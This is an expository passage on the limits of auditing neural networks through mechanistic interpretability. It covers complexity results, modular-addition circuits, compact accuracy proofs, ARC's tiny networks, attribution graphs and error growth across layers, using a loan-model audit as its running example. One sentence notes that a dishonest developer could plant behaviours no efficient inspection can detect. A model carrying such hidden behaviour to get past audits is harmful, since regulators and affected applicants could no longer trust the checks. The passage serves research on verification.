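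An example in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* shows that removing components one at a time can miss the smallest circuit. A toy network has two yes-or-no inputs, $x_1$ and $x_2$, and six components. The first copies $x_2$, the second and third copy $x_1$, the fourth and fifth each compute whether the two inputs differ, and the sixth is always off. The output is on if an odd number of components are on. The two copies of $x_1$ cancel, as do the fourth and fifth components, so the output always equals $x_2$. The first three components together reproduce this output, and removing any one of them makes the circuit fail. Removing single components therefore can't shrink this circuit, even though the first component alone is enough.

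If $x_1$ stands for the applicant's district, four of the six components depend on the district, including two in the circuit the auditor found. She could easily conclude that the network uses the district, although it never affects the output. The second and fourth components together also reproduce the output. This second circuit shares no components with the first, and each circuit stops reproducing the output if any of its components is removed.

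If adding components to a working circuit never broke it, removing components one at a time would be enough to reach any smaller working circuit inside the one already found. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* calls this condition monotonicity. Mondorf and colleagues' merged circuits show that it doesn't always hold in trained networks.

### Shallow models can be hard too

*What makes an Ensemble (Un) Interpretable?* (Bassan, Amir and colleagues, 2025) shows that a collection of shallow rules is often hard to check, which suggests that nesting isn't the main source of difficulty. The paper studies ensembles, in which many simple models vote on a decision. For ensembles of decision trees or of perceptrons, the questions in Barceló and colleagues' table are as hard as for multilayer perceptrons, even if every tree is tiny.

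Checking takes less computation when there are few trees. Each application ends in one leaf of every tree, so an algorithm can go through the combinations of leaves. Three trees with 100 leaves each have a million combinations, while a hundred trees with three leaves each have about $5 \times 10^{47}$, even though both have 300 leaves in total. Bassan and colleagues therefore recommend a few deep trees over many shallow ones. Llama3-8B's bag of heuristics for arithmetic, with its thousands of small rules, is much closer to many shallow trees.

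Even with only two perceptrons, some questions are hard to answer. Suppose each adds up the points for an applicant's answers, and one outputs yes if the total is at least 1,000,003 while the other outputs yes if it is at most 1,000,003. Both output yes only if the total is exactly 1,000,003. Deciding whether any combination of answers gives that total is the subset sum problem, which is NP-complete when the numbers have many digits.

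Additive models, which pass each input through its own function and add the results, are simpler still. In *Additive Models Explained*, Bassan, Moshkovitz and Katz (2025) found that if every input has a short list of possible values, an algorithm can quickly find the fewest changes that flip a decision and the smallest set of inputs that guarantees the decision. But showing that an input never affects any decision, which is what the regulator wants to know about the district, is coNP-complete.

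For example, suppose an additive model approves applicants with at least 100 points. Living in one district is worth 5 points, and every other answer is worth a multiple of 10. The district then never changes a decision, because 5 extra points can't lift anyone from 90 to 100. If the other answers had less regular values, the auditor would have to show that no combination of them gives a total of at least 95 but less than 100, which is again like subset sum.

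The regulator could avoid the problem by requiring the district to be worth 0 points, which the auditor can check by looking at one number. The flat model's main advantage is that this stricter claim is easy to check and implies the one the regulator cares about, though other absence claims can still be hard to check. A nested network where every feature leads to the score usually has no such number.

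Inputs to an additive model can also be ranked, as they were for the perceptron. According to *Provably Explaining Neural Additive Models* (Bassan, Elboher and colleagues, 2026), finding the smallest set of inputs that guarantees a general network's decision can require exponentially many calls to a verifier, and each call is an NP-hard problem. For an additive model whose functions are small neural networks, the paper's algorithm first works out how far each input could move the total towards the opposite decision, then ranks the inputs and searches the ranking. For 1,000 inputs, the search takes about ten more calls.

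### Proving that something is unnecessary

The ten-layer network for the shrunken tent map in the second section had 20 units but needed only two. An auditor who could prove that a model is needlessly complex could replace it with a simpler one and check that instead. In *Less Is Harder Than More*, Simas (2026) studies one form of this problem: proving that an input can be removed without changing any decision. The preprint shows that this is coNP-complete for models given as compact circuits, even with only two possible decisions.

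A simple construction shows why. Suppose a model answers "yes" exactly when an input $z$ is on and the other inputs satisfy some logical formula. Then $z$ is unnecessary exactly when nothing satisfies the formula, and checking this is a standard coNP-complete problem. Safely removing an input therefore requires a proof that covers every case, though we can keep it without one. Simas's theorem is about inputs, but the same construction works if $z$ is an internal feature that copies an input.

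Simas also audited a decision tree that classifies handwritten digits, having reduced each image to 16 blocks with four possible brightness levels. Eleven blocks were enough to determine every prediction on 510 distinct test images, but 15 were necessary across all 4,294,967,296 possible inputs. An auditor who relied on the test images could therefore have declared five blocks unnecessary when only one was. Simas acknowledges that some of the inputs that make the difference don't look like plausible handwriting, so the auditor first has to decide which inputs her claim should cover.

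He only had to compare leaves with different predictions, rather than run the tree on four billion inputs, because each of its 121 leaves covers a whole range of block values. He concludes more generally that known structure can make such audits fast, but that finding and validating the structure is additional work. A bank that hands over only a network's weights leaves all of that work to the auditor. If the bank also supplies a decomposition and a proof that it matches the network, the auditor may only have to check the proof.

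### From worst cases to real audits

All of these theorems concern the worst case. A problem is hard in this sense if no fast algorithm solves every instance, even if most instances are easy. The document problem is easy with seven documents, and hard instances with thousands of documents may need an arrangement that no bank would use. Trained networks could have regularities that make them much easier to check than the networks in the proofs. Barceló and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest looking for properties that determine how hard a model is to interpret in practice.

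Adolfi and colleagues reply that researchers know too little about trained networks to assume such regularities. They add that the evidence so far is against these regularities, since current methods often find circuits that are unfaithful or too large. This evidence is fairly weak because poor methods can also produce poor results, as Li and Subramani's comparison of scoring methods suggests.

Some checks may still be feasible in practice, because engineers routinely solve large instances of some NP-complete problems with SAT solvers, programs that search for ways to satisfy a logical formula. Adolfi and colleagues point out that an auditor could translate the search for a small sufficient circuit on known inputs into such a formula. Verifiers for neural networks also solve an NP-hard problem, and they already work on some vision models. The same translation isn't available for circuits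 that have to work on every input, so these methods are more promising for explaining particular decisions than for checking the regulator's claim.

Many audits don't need exact answers. By running a model on 10,000 random applications, an auditor can estimate the share it approves to within about one percentage point, however the model works inside. Counting is hard when the auditor needs an exact number, or an estimate whose error is small compared with the share itself, which may be tiny if a mechanism affects very few applicants.

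The worst case becomes more relevant when a developer wants a model to pass an audit that it should fail. Ordinary training isn't designed to produce networks that are hard to check, but a dishonest developer could try to produce one. If standard cryptographic assumptions hold, developers can plant some behaviours that no efficient inspection can find.

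## Small learned algorithms that have been checked from end to end

Hardness theorems don't rule out explaining a particular network, and researchers have explained a few small ones almost completely. These networks are the best case for inspection, but even for them, an explanation that fits well is not yet a proof, and proving it correct can take more work than finding it.

### Addition on five circles

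Adding modulo 113 means adding two numbers from 0 to 112 and subtracting 113 if the total is 113 or more, so 100 + 50 gives 37. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a one-layer transformer with 512 MLP neurons to do this. The network soon memorised the 30 per cent of the 12,769 possible pairs used for training. After about 10,000 passes through this data, it began to get nearly all the other pairs right. Researchers call this sudden, delayed generalisation grokking.

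The network represents numbers as angles on five circles, like the hours on a clock face. On one circle, each increase of 1 is 14/113 of a full turn. Ignoring full turns, 100 lies 44/113 of a turn from the start and 50 lies 22/113 from it. Adding the angles gives 66/113, which is where 37 lies. On the other four circles, the steps are 35/113, 41/113, 42/113 and 52/113 of a turn.

For a circle with steps of $k/113$, let $w = 2\pi k/113$. The computation for inputs $a$ and $b$ has four steps:

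1. The network looks up $\cos(wa)$, $\sin(wa)$, $\cos(wb)$ and $\sin(wb)$.
2. The attention heads and MLP neurons multiply these values to get the cosine and sine of the combined angle:

$$\cos(w(a+b)) = \cos(wa)\cos(wb) - \sin(wa)\sin(wb)$$
$$\sin(w(a+b)) = \sin(wa)\cos(wb) + \cos(wa)\sin(wb)$$

3. For every candidate answer $c$, the output weights combine the two results into a score:

$$\cos(w(a+b-c)) = \cos(w(a+b))\cos(wc) + \sin(w(a+b))\sin(wc)$$

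4. The network adds up the scores from the five circles, and the candidate with the highest total wins.

The score on each circle is 1 for the right answer and less for any other. A single circle can barely separate some wrong answers from the right one. On the circle where each step is 14/113 of a turn, eight steps come to almost a full turn, so 45 scores 0.998 as the answer to 100 + 50, against 1 for the right answer, 37. With all five circles weighted equally, 37 gets a total of 5 and 45 gets about 1.4. The highest-scoring wrong answers are 16 away from the right one and get 2.59.

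This algorithm reuses its features heavily. Each of the four values from the first step appears in both formulas of the second. The cosine of the combined angle then contributes to all 113 scores, and the sine contributes to all but the score for 0. The features mean the same thing in every use, which makes the idealised algorithm easy to check. Its scores depend only on how far a candidate is from the right answer, so an auditor needs to check 56 distances instead of 113 candidates for each of 12,769 pairs.

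An inspector still has to show that the real network follows the idealised algorithm, and Nanda and colleagues present several kinds of evidence that it does. The weights that lead from the neurons to the scores consist of sines and cosines for the five circles, apart from a remainder of less than 0.55 per cent. For each of 433 neurons, a simple formula involving a single circle captures more than 85 per cent of the variance. Replacing those neurons with their formulas raised the loss by only 3 per cent and didn't change the accuracy. Removing any one circle from the scores seriously harmed performance, while removing everything except the five circles lowered the loss by 70 per cent. The lookup values also contain a sixth circle, which later parts hardly use, so someone who inspected only the first step would have wrongly included it in the algorithm.

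This is about as good as evidence from ablation gets, but it isn't a guarantee. The idealised scores account for 95 per cent of the variance in the real ones. With equal weights, the winning margin is at least 2.41, so the right answer is certain to win only if every real score is within about 1.2 of its ideal value. The 95 per cent figure is an average over all pairs and candidates, so it can't establish that for each pair.

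A computer can run the network on all 12,769 pairs and compare its answers with the correct ones, so the explanation isn't needed to establish that the network is correct. The task is useful mainly for testing methods of inspection, because researchers can check a method's conclusions against the results of that comparison.

The circuit for adding angles formed between about 1,400 and 9,400 passes through the training data, while the network still got most unseen pairs wrong. *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023), which replicates the result, attributes these errors to interference from the memorised answers. An auditor who found the circuit at that stage could have described it correctly and still been wrong to conclude that the network could add.

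### Two algorithms with the same answers

Networks trained on the same task don't always learn this algorithm. In *The Clock and the Pizza* (2023), Zhong, Liu and colleagues trained transformers to add modulo 59. Those with ordinary attention used the algorithm above, which they call the clock. When the researchers fixed the attention to weight both numbers equally, the networks still placed the numbers on circles but combined them differently.

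The alternative, called the pizza, takes the midpoint between the two numbers on the circle instead of adding their angles. On a 12-hour clock face, the pairs 1 and 3, 12 and 4, and 7 and 9 all add up to 4, and their midpoints all lie on the line through the centre that joins 2 and 8. Every sum has its own line, so the network can find the answer from the line that contains the midpoint. The pizza requires absolute values, which are easy to build from ReLU units, while the clock requires multiplication, which the network can do with attention.

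The pizza has a weakness that the clock lacks. The midpoint of 1 and 7 is the centre of the face, and so is the midpoint of 2 and 8, although the sums differ. In the formula for the pizza's score, an extra factor shrinks towards zero as the two numbers approach opposite sides of the circle:

$$|\cos(w(a-b)/2)|\,\cos(w(a+b-c)).$$

The pizza network makes up for this by using more circles, since numbers that are opposite on one circle are usually not opposite on another. It got 32.8 per cent of sums right with only one circle left in place, and 91.4 per cent with three. The clock network needed only three circles to get every sum right.

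Both networks are always right when they use all their circles, so you can't tell from their answers alone which algorithm they use, but you can from their scores. When Zhong and colleagues isolated single circles in the pizza network, the pizza formula explained about 99 per cent of the variance in the scores. The clock formula still explained about 75 per cent, even though it describes the wrong algorithm. An auditor who didn't know about the pizza algorithm might accept the clock as a rough description and attribute the rest to noise. She would then have no reason to test numbers on opposite sides of a circle, where this network is weakest.

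Many networks use neither algorithm in a recognisable form. Only 34 per cent of the one-layer transformers in the study arranged the numbers in clean circles, and the share fell to about 10, 12 and 6 per cent with two, three and four layers. The others arranged them in lines or more complicated curves, which the researchers left for later work. Many of these networks had weakened attention, so the percentages don't carry over to ordinary transformers. Still, the field's best-known complete explanation covers only some of the networks that solve the task.

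Some of this variety may be superficial. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) looks for one abstract algorithm behind the different circuits. If there is one, an auditor could check the algorithm once and then check only how each network implements it.

The mechanism a network used for multiplication modulo 113 looked messy but turned out to be a familiar one. Earlier researchers had analysed it with the circles that suit addition and found that the network seemed to use every possible frequency. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) attributes the mess to the choice of circles. Every number from 1 to 112 is a power of 3 modulo 113. For example, 7 is $3^8$ and 81 is $3^4$, so their product is $3^{12}$, which is 2. Multiplying numbers therefore amounts to adding exponents. When the numbers are arranged by exponent, only a few frequencies remain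 and the neurons fall into clear groups. This arrangement made the network much easier to read without changing how nested it was.

### How many explanations fit one network

An explanation that fits a network would be more reassuring if it were the only one that did. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, tested whether only one explanation fit by listing every candidate for networks small enough to allow it. One network had two hidden layers of three neurons each and computed XOR, which is on when exactly one of its two inputs is on.

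The researchers counted 85 different circuits that each reproduce the network's output perfectly when the rest of the network is removed. They then tried to interpret each neuron as a logic gate, such as AND or OR. Suppose a neuron's activation is 0 when both inputs are off, 1 when one is on, and 2 when both are on. The neuron computes OR if we count 1 and 2 as "on", but AND if we count only 2. Both interpretations fit the neuron's activations, and the interpretation of later neurons has to change to match the one chosen. The circuits had an average of 535.8 consistent interpretations each, for a total of 45,543.

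The researchers also worked in the other direction, starting from two possible algorithms for XOR and searching for places where the network might carry them out. They required that changing a step in the algorithm always have the same effect as changing the corresponding neurons. Both algorithms passed this test, in 159 different placements, so the stricter causal test didn't single out one explanation either.

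The problem got worse in larger networks. Widening the hidden layers from two neurons to five raised the median number of interpretations from 38 to 910,000. In a larger network that distinguishes handwritten zeros from ones, the researchers found 3,209 working circuits in the last few layers alone.

The difficulty is probably smaller than these numbers suggest. The test for an XOR circuit is lenient, since the circuit has to get only four combinations of inputs right, with some added noise. Méloux and colleagues also count two explanations as incompatible if they place the same algorithm in different neurons, so many of the 45,543 may be near-duplicates. When they trained one network to compute several gates at once, the number of interpretations fell, at least up to four gates. They had expected that a network with more tasks would use its neurons more efficiently. The result suggests that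 sharing a network between tasks can narrow down the possible explanations, although they didn't measure how many features the tasks shared.

Whether the ambiguity matters depends on what the auditor wants to do. If she wants to predict the output, she can use any explanation that always predicts it correctly. But if she wants to show that no neuron computes AND, finding one such explanation without AND isn't enough, because another may include it. The same problem would arise in a loan model if a neuron could be read as either "missed payments" or "lives in this district".

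### From an explanation to a proof

One way to grade an explanation is to see how much it helps with a proof. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) trained 151 small transformers to output the largest of four numbers from 0 to 63. Each transformer had one attention head and no MLP, and each started from a different random starting point. On average, they were right for 99.92 per cent of the 16,777,216 possible sequences.

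The researchers reverse-engineered one network and confirmed that the others work in much the same way. The head attends more to larger numbers and copies what it attends to. Each increase of 1 in a number multiplies the attention it gets by about 3.4. In the sequence 62, 62, 62, 63, the 63 gets about 53 per cent of the attention and the three 62s share the rest.

They then used this explanation to prove lower bounds on accuracy. A lower bound of 90 per cent, for example, guarantees that the network is right for at least 90 per cent of sequences. Where the explanation leaves something out, the proof has to assume that the missing part lowers accuracy as much as possible. They judge each proof by its length, estimated as the number of arithmetic operations needed to calculate the bound, and by how close the bound is to the true accuracy. A proof that accuracy is at least zero is short but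 useless, while one that runs the network on every sequence gives the exact accuracy but is very long.

Altogether the researchers compared 102 strategies. The table gives averages over the 151 networks for four of them.

| Strategy | Operations | Guaranteed accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Run the network on every sequence | About 140 trillion | 99.92% |
| Check only sequences with at most three different numbers | About 34 million | 95.3% |
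| Check pairs of numbers and assume the worst about the third | About 2 million | 70.2% |
| The same, without a correction for shared variables | About 2 million | 34.9% |

The second strategy works because attention produces a weighted average. For the sequence 12, 40, 5, 20, the proof considers sequences with the same maximum, 40, and the same last number, 20, whose other places contain only those two numbers and at most one other number from the original. If the network gets all of these right, it must also get the original right. The auditor can therefore reuse one check for many sequences. The proof is about four million times shorter than the exhaustive one and loses less than five percentage points.

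The last two rows show how much the guarantee weakens when the auditor ignores that two parts share an input. If she looks for the worst case of each part separately, she may combine values that can't occur together, as with the ranges of the tent map's units. To correct for this, she moves the average effect of the shared variable from one part to the other before looking for worst cases. Without this correction, the guarantee falls from 70.2 to 34.9 per cent for the same networks and a proof of about the same length.

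Proof length and tightness are useful for judging explanations because a vague explanation tends to give a long proof, a weak bound or both. Gross and colleagues found that shorter proofs relied on more detailed knowledge of the mechanism. Among proofs of the same kind, bounds were tighter for networks that matched the explanation more closely. This relationship was fairly loose, and for the kind of proof with the clearest trend, closeness of match explained about 41 per cent of the variation in tightness.

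Even the 95.3 per cent guarantee leaves room for errors on about 787,000 sequences, so it can't support an absence claim like the regulator's.

### Structureless noise

To shorten the proofs further, the researchers had to deal with the small part of the network that their explanation doesn't cover. The head's attention depends almost entirely on the size of the number it attends to. This pattern is about 620 times as strong as the next one in the table of attention scores, so the explanation is nearly perfect by ordinary standards.

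That table is the product of several smaller tables of weights, and multiplying them out makes the proof longer. Gross and colleagues tried to avoid this multiplication by keeping only the main pattern in each smaller table and assuming the leftovers combine in the worst possible way. The resulting bound on the total error was orders of magnitude larger than the actual error, so the guarantee on accuracy was worthless.

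A sum with many small terms has the same difficulty. If 1,000 leftovers each contribute 0.01 with a random sign, their total is typically about 0.3, but it would be 10 if all the signs agreed. The auditor can rule this out by adding up all 1,000 terms, but she may have no shorter way to prove it. The researchers call such leftovers structureless noise, and they suspect there is often no short explanation for why the errors don't build up. They found this problem in a single-layer network, and larger models have many more places where leftovers can combine.

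Compact proofs have since helped with a disagreement about more complicated tasks. Modular addition is one group operation, and combining two shuffles of a few cards into one is another. *A Toy Model of Universality* and a 2024 paper by Stander and colleagues both explained how networks learn to combine shuffles. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) write in *Evaluating Explanations* that the two explanations seemed valid for the same model but contradict each other. Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024) described their own circuit in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* and used compact proofs to check it. Ayonrinde and Jaburi consider this a promising way to choose between explanations in general. Jaburi helped to develop the proofs, so this isn't an independent verdict, but the reasoning is sound, because a proof has to account for every input and not just well-chosen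 examples that can make a wrong explanation look convincing.

### Networks that remain unexplained

Gross and colleagues suggest replacing worst-case assumptions with typical ones. An auditor would then treat whatever the explanation leaves out as random and accept an estimate instead of a guarantee. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit that works on the theory of such estimates, has published *AlgZoo*, a collection of tiny networks for trying this approach, with between 8 and 1,408 weights each. ARC has spent the most time on a family of networks that read a sequence of numbers and output the position of the second largest.

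These are recurrent networks, which read one number at a time and apply the same weights at every step. They reuse their parts as thoroughly as the tent map network did. The inputs can be any real numbers, so nobody can test every sequence.

ARC asks for an estimate of the network's accuracy derived from its weights, without running it on examples. The estimate should be at least as accurate as random sampling with the same amount of computation. This standard is hard to meet because sampling is very efficient. For a network that is right 95 per cent of the time, 10,000 random sequences typically give its accuracy to within about 0.2 percentage points.

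| Weights | Length of sequence | Accuracy | ARC's assessment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2 | Wrong about once in 13,000 | Fully understood |
| 32 | 3 | 98.5% | More or less understood |
| 432 | 10 | 95.3% | Not understood |

The 10-weight network divides the possible pairs of inputs into six regions and computes a different weighted sum in each. ARC checked the regions one by one and found that the network is always right in four of them. In the other two, it should compare the inputs with equal weights, but the weights differ by about one part in 2,000, which accounts for the errors. ARC's calculation took a handful of operations, while sampling would have needed tens of thousands of examples to find such a low error rate.

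ARC also has a stricter test for full understanding, which measures how much information an explanation assumes. A check that could equally well have come out either way counts as one bit. The checks for the 10-weight network add up to about 40 bits, which is plausibly no more than training had to put into the weights. The number of regions grows exponentially with depth, so a list of them would soon contain far more information than the network itself. For the 32-weight network, ARC had to use approximate symmetries between regions to keep the list short.

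For the 432-weight network, the researchers looked for features instead. The values of two of its 16 neurons add up to the largest number so far. At each step, one neuron takes the sum of the pair's previous values, and the other takes the amount by which the new number exceeds that sum, or zero if it doesn't. For the sequence 3, 5, 2, the pair has the values 0 and 3, then 3 and 2, then 5 and 0. Their sums are 3, 5 and 5, the correct maxima. An auditor who checks this step once knows that it works for positive numbers in a sequence of any length.

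Three more neurons build on this pair. One computes how far the latest number falls short of the maximum so far. The other two do the same after leaving one earlier number out of the maximum. Leaving a number out is useful because, if it is the largest, the maximum of the rest is the second largest. The researchers used this idea to design by hand a 22-neuron network that is right 99 per cent of the time.

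The trained network mostly doesn't match that design. ARC could not find counterparts for most of its neurons, and the 11 neurons ARC hadn't explained are mostly densely connected. The weights in the explained part only roughly equal the neat values in the description, and the resulting errors matter more for the more complex neurons. ARC has therefore been unable to turn its partial explanation into a competitive estimate of accuracy, and says doing so would be a major research breakthrough.

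An auditor can fail ARC's test and still know something useful about the network. She could estimate its average accuracy by running it on a sample of inputs. An estimate from the weights would be more valuable for very rare failures. If a model failed once in a billion cases, she would probably have to run it about a billion times to see one failure.

### What a complete explanation costs

A network's size is a poor guide to how hard it is to check. The network for addition modulo 113 has about 227,000 weights, judging by its published dimensions, yet researchers understand it far better than ARC's network, which has 432. The larger network does the same simple calculation on each of five circles, so one description covers most of it. ARC's network also repeats the same calculation at every step, but most of that calculation has no known description. Reuse makes a network easier to check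 only after someone has understood the reused part.

Finding the description can take more work than any other part of the check, and the length of a proof doesn't include that work. The multiplication network looked opaque until somebody arranged the numbers by exponent. But an auditor may be able to reuse one description for many models. Gross and colleagues worked out their explanation on one network, and their proofs also applied to the other 150. For a new network, the auditor would first have to confirm that it uses the same algorithm, since a change as modest as weaker attention can lead a network to learn the "pizza" algorithm instead of the "clock" algorithm.

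Nanda and colleagues could ignore whatever their explanation left out because they could test every pair. In the task with four numbers, bounding the unexplained part with less computation reduced the guarantee from 99.92 to 95.3 per cent, and then to 70.2 per cent.

Whether this kind of checking is worthwhile depends on the size of the simplest alternative, a lookup table. A table for addition modulo 113 has 12,769 rows, and checking it is easier than explaining the network. A table for the largest of ten numbers from 0 to 63 would have more than $10^{18}$ rows. The number of operations in the proof with the 95.3 per cent guarantee grows only with the square of the sequence's length, so ten numbers would take about six times as many as four. For longer sequences, the nested network could therefore be much easier to verify than the table, provided that a guarantee with some exceptions is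 enough. An auditor who has to rule out every bad sequence also has to account for every leftover that could change an answer. For the networks that find the largest of four numbers, the only strategy in the comparison that gave an exact result was to run them on all 16,777,216 sequences.

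## How explanation errors build up across the layers of large models

Gross and colleagues worked with single-layer networks and a fixed set of inputs, so they could measure how much the unexplained part weakened their proofs. Large language models have dozens of layers, and current explanations of them are approximate at every layer. Condition (b) requires small errors to stay small as one part feeds into the next. If the errors grow instead, an auditor could describe each layer almost correctly and still be wrong about what the model does.

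### Standing in for the MLP blocks

In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) at Anthropic interpret language models by analyzing a replacement model. According to Neuronpedia, researchers from Anthropic, Decode, EleutherAI, Goodfire and Google DeepMind have since replicated and extended this work.

An ordinary transcoder imitates one MLP block. Ameisen and colleagues used cross-layer transcoders, in which a feature takes its input from the residual stream at one layer and can contribute to the output of that layer's block and every later block. The estimate of what the block at layer $\ell$ adds to the stream is

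$$\hat{y}_\ell = \sum_{k \le \ell} W_{k \to \ell}\, a_k,$$

where $a_k$ lists the strengths of the features at layer $k$, most of which are zero, and $W_{k \to \ell}$ is a table of learned weights. The largest version for an 18-layer research model had 10 million features, with about 88 active per token and a normalised reconstruction error of 11.5 per cent. For Claude 3.5 Haiku, the largest had 30 million features, with about 235 active per token and an error of 21.7 per cent.

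The researchers then ran the 18-layer model with the transcoder in place of all its MLP blocks. Its most likely next token matched the original's on only half of the test prompts. The test left out tokens that the original predicted with high confidence, which would have been easier to match. Even so, an auditor studying this replacement would often be explaining an answer that the original doesn't give.

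Ameisen and colleagues therefore correct the replacement separately for each prompt. If a block adds 5.0 to some entry of the stream and the transcoder adds 4.6, an error term supplies the missing 0.4. They also fix the attention patterns and rescaling factors at their values in the original. The corrected replacement exactly matches the original's output, but this is no evidence that the explanation is right, because the error terms would make any transcoder match. On another prompt the missing amount might be −0.7, so the auditor can't reuse the correction.

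### Tracing one output

An attribution graph shows how the corrected replacement produces one output. Its nodes are the prompt's tokens, the active features, the error terms and the possible next tokens. When attention and rescaling are held fixed, the input to each feature is the sum of contributions from earlier nodes, and each arrow represents one of those contributions.

Suppose a bank uses a language model to read loan applications, and a feature for refusal receives 2 units from "missed payments", 1 from "low income" and 1 from an error term. An auditor can trace the first three units further back. She can't trace the last unit, which might depend on the applicant's district, because error terms have no incoming arrows.

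Ameisen and colleagues score graphs in two ways. The completeness score gives partial credit by measuring how much of the input to the important nodes doesn't come from error terms. The replacement score counts only influence on the output that starts at the prompt's tokens rather than at an error term. On one example prompt, the graph from the cross-layer transcoder scored 0.80 for completeness and 0.61 for replacement. A graph from ordinary transcoders, one per layer, scored almost the same for completeness (0.78) but only 0.37 for replacement.

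Longer chains probably explain much of this difference. If 80 per cent of the input to every node is explained, then 64 per cent of the influence is explained over two steps and 33 per cent over five. On another prompt, the average path from the tokens to the output had 2.3 steps with the cross-layer transcoder and 3.7 with ordinary ones. An auditor who explained the same share of each step could end up with a much poorer account of the answer when the path had more steps.

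Cross-layer transcoders shorten the chains partly by leaving out steps that the original model may take. For the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", ordinary transcoders show a path through seven Copenhagen features in a row, which the cross-layer version merges into features at the first layer. The cross-layer graph is easier to read, but it does not show the Copenhagen and Denmark features that strengthen each other over several layers in the ordinary transcoders. If the original model works this way too, the cross-layer graph describes the wrong mechanism.

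### How often a graph is satisfying

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, used these graphs to trace how Haiku gets from Dallas to Austin. They estimate that the graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, which is their own judgement and not a score on a random sample. They also say that even the successful cases capture only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms, and that a graph is a hypothesis to test on the original model. The estimate dates from March 2025 and concerns a model released in 2024, so it may not describe current tools well.

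The graphs show what an attention head moves from one token to another, but not why it attends to that token. When Ameisen and colleagues traced how the 18-layer model abbreviates "National Digital Analytics Group", the word "National" had hardly any influence in the graph. They suspect that the word mainly affects attention. In the loan model, a head could attend to the applicant's income in one district and to her debts in another. The graph would show income or debts leading to the decision, but the auditor wouldn't see that the district determined which of them counted.

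Graphs are also too large to read in full. Even a short prompt can produce millions of arrows, so the researchers keep only the nodes and arrows that most influence the output. This typically reduces the number of nodes by nine tenths and the behaviour explained by a fifth. For one prompt, a graph with 236 nodes had a completeness score of 0.87, one with 55 nodes had 0.70, and one with 27 nodes had 0.58.

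The graphs are less useful for showing that a mechanism is absent. In about half of the poems they examined, Lindsey and colleagues found that Haiku activated features for a rhyming word before starting the line that ends with that word. For the other poems, they can't tell whether the model didn't plan the rhyme or the transcoder has no feature for the planned word.

A claim about all inputs would require connections that hold for every prompt. Ameisen and colleagues can calculate a fixed weight between any two features from the transcoder, but millions of features share the same residual stream, so nearly all of them are connected. Many of the largest weights join features that are never active together and so have no effect. The researchers filter these out by measuring how often features are active together in a sample of text. This makes the connections easier to interpret, but it also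 removes any connection that matters only for inputs missing from the sample.

### A bound on the final error

The earlier bound for a chain of ten steps assumed that every step adds the same error and multiplies existing errors by the same factor. The layers of a large model differ, so we need a more general bound. It is simplest to derive for an uncorrected replacement with one transcoder per layer. Let $F_\ell$ be the effect of layer $\ell$ on the residual stream in the original and $G_\ell$ its effect in the replacement. The two streams after that layer are

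$$h_\ell = F_\ell(h_{\ell-1}), \qquad \hat{h}_\ell = G_\ell(\hat{h}_{\ell-1}).$$

Both start from the same prompt, so the initial error is zero. Suppose that $F_\ell$ and $G_\ell$ differ by at most $\varepsilon_\ell$ when they receive the same input. Suppose also that if two inputs to $F_\ell$ differ by some amount, the outputs differ by at most $r_\ell$ times that amount. We can call $r_\ell$ the layer's amplification. The error after layer $\ell$ then has two parts:

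$$\|h_\ell - \hat{h}_\ell\| \le \|F_\ell(h_{\ell-1}) - F_\ell(\hat{h}_{\ell-1})\| + \|F_\ell(\hat{h}_{\ell-1}) - G_\ell(\hat{h}_{\ell-1})\|.$$

The first part is the old error after the layer has acted on it, which is at most $r_\ell$ times its previous size. The second is the new error, which is at most $\varepsilon_\ell$. After three layers, the total is at most $r_3 r_2 \varepsilon_1 + r_3 \varepsilon_2 + \varepsilon_3$. After $L$ layers,

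$$\|h_L - \hat{h}_L\| \le \sum_{\ell=1}^{L} \varepsilon_\ell \prod_{k=\ell+1}^{L} r_k.$$

In words, the final error is at most the sum over all layers of each layer's error times the amplification of every later layer.

For a model with 60 layers and the same error $\varepsilon$ at each, the bound is $60\varepsilon$ if the amplification is 1. If the amplification is 1.1, the bound is $(1.1^{60} - 1)/0.1$, or about $3{,}035\varepsilon$. With an error of 0.1 per cent of the stream's size at each layer, the auditor could guarantee a final error of at most 6 per cent in the first case. In the second, the bound would be 303 per cent, which is useless. About half of that 303 per cent comes from the first seven layers, because their errors pass through nearly all the others.

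An amplification factor of 1.1 per layer isn't extreme. A transformer layer adds its output to the residual stream, so an existing error passes through unchanged, but the error can also change what the layer adds. If that change is a tenth as large as the error and points in the same direction, the error grows by a factor of 1.1.

Most of this growth comes from nesting. An error in the first layer can become about 277 times as large by the end of the model. If each of the 59 later layers responded only to that error, it could become at most 6.9 times as large (1 + 59 × 0.1). The rest of the growth occurs because layers also respond to earlier layers' responses, along about $6 \times 10^{17}$ possible routes through the model.

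A shallow mechanism avoids this. If 60 rules each read only the application, and the model adds up their results, an error of $\varepsilon$ in every rule gives a total error of at most $60\varepsilon$, the same bound as for the nested model with an amplification of 1. With an amplification of 0.9, the nested model has a lower bound, which stays below $10\varepsilon$ however many layers it has. So nesting makes errors harder to control only when the layers amplify them.

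These are worst cases. If the errors at different layers point in unrelated directions, the total is typically about $7.7\varepsilon$ with an amplification of 1. With an amplification of 1.1, it is typically about $664\varepsilon$, even if every error is fully amplified. But the auditor would have to show that the errors are unrelated, and structureless noise makes such claims hard to prove efficiently.

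$\varepsilon_\ell$ must also cover the inputs that the replacement produces, which already contain errors from earlier layers. Ameisen and colleagues trained their transcoders only on activations from the original model, so their figures of 11.5 and 21.7 per cent may not hold when the replacement runs on its own output.

### How fast errors grow in practice

Ameisen and colleagues tested whether the corrected replacement works like the original by making the same change to the activations in both models and comparing the effects in later layers. One layer after the change, the effects had a cosine similarity of about 0.8 (1 means that they point in the same direction, 0 that they are at right angles) and a normalised squared error of about 0.4. The error terms had given both models identical activations before the change, but the models still responded to it differently.

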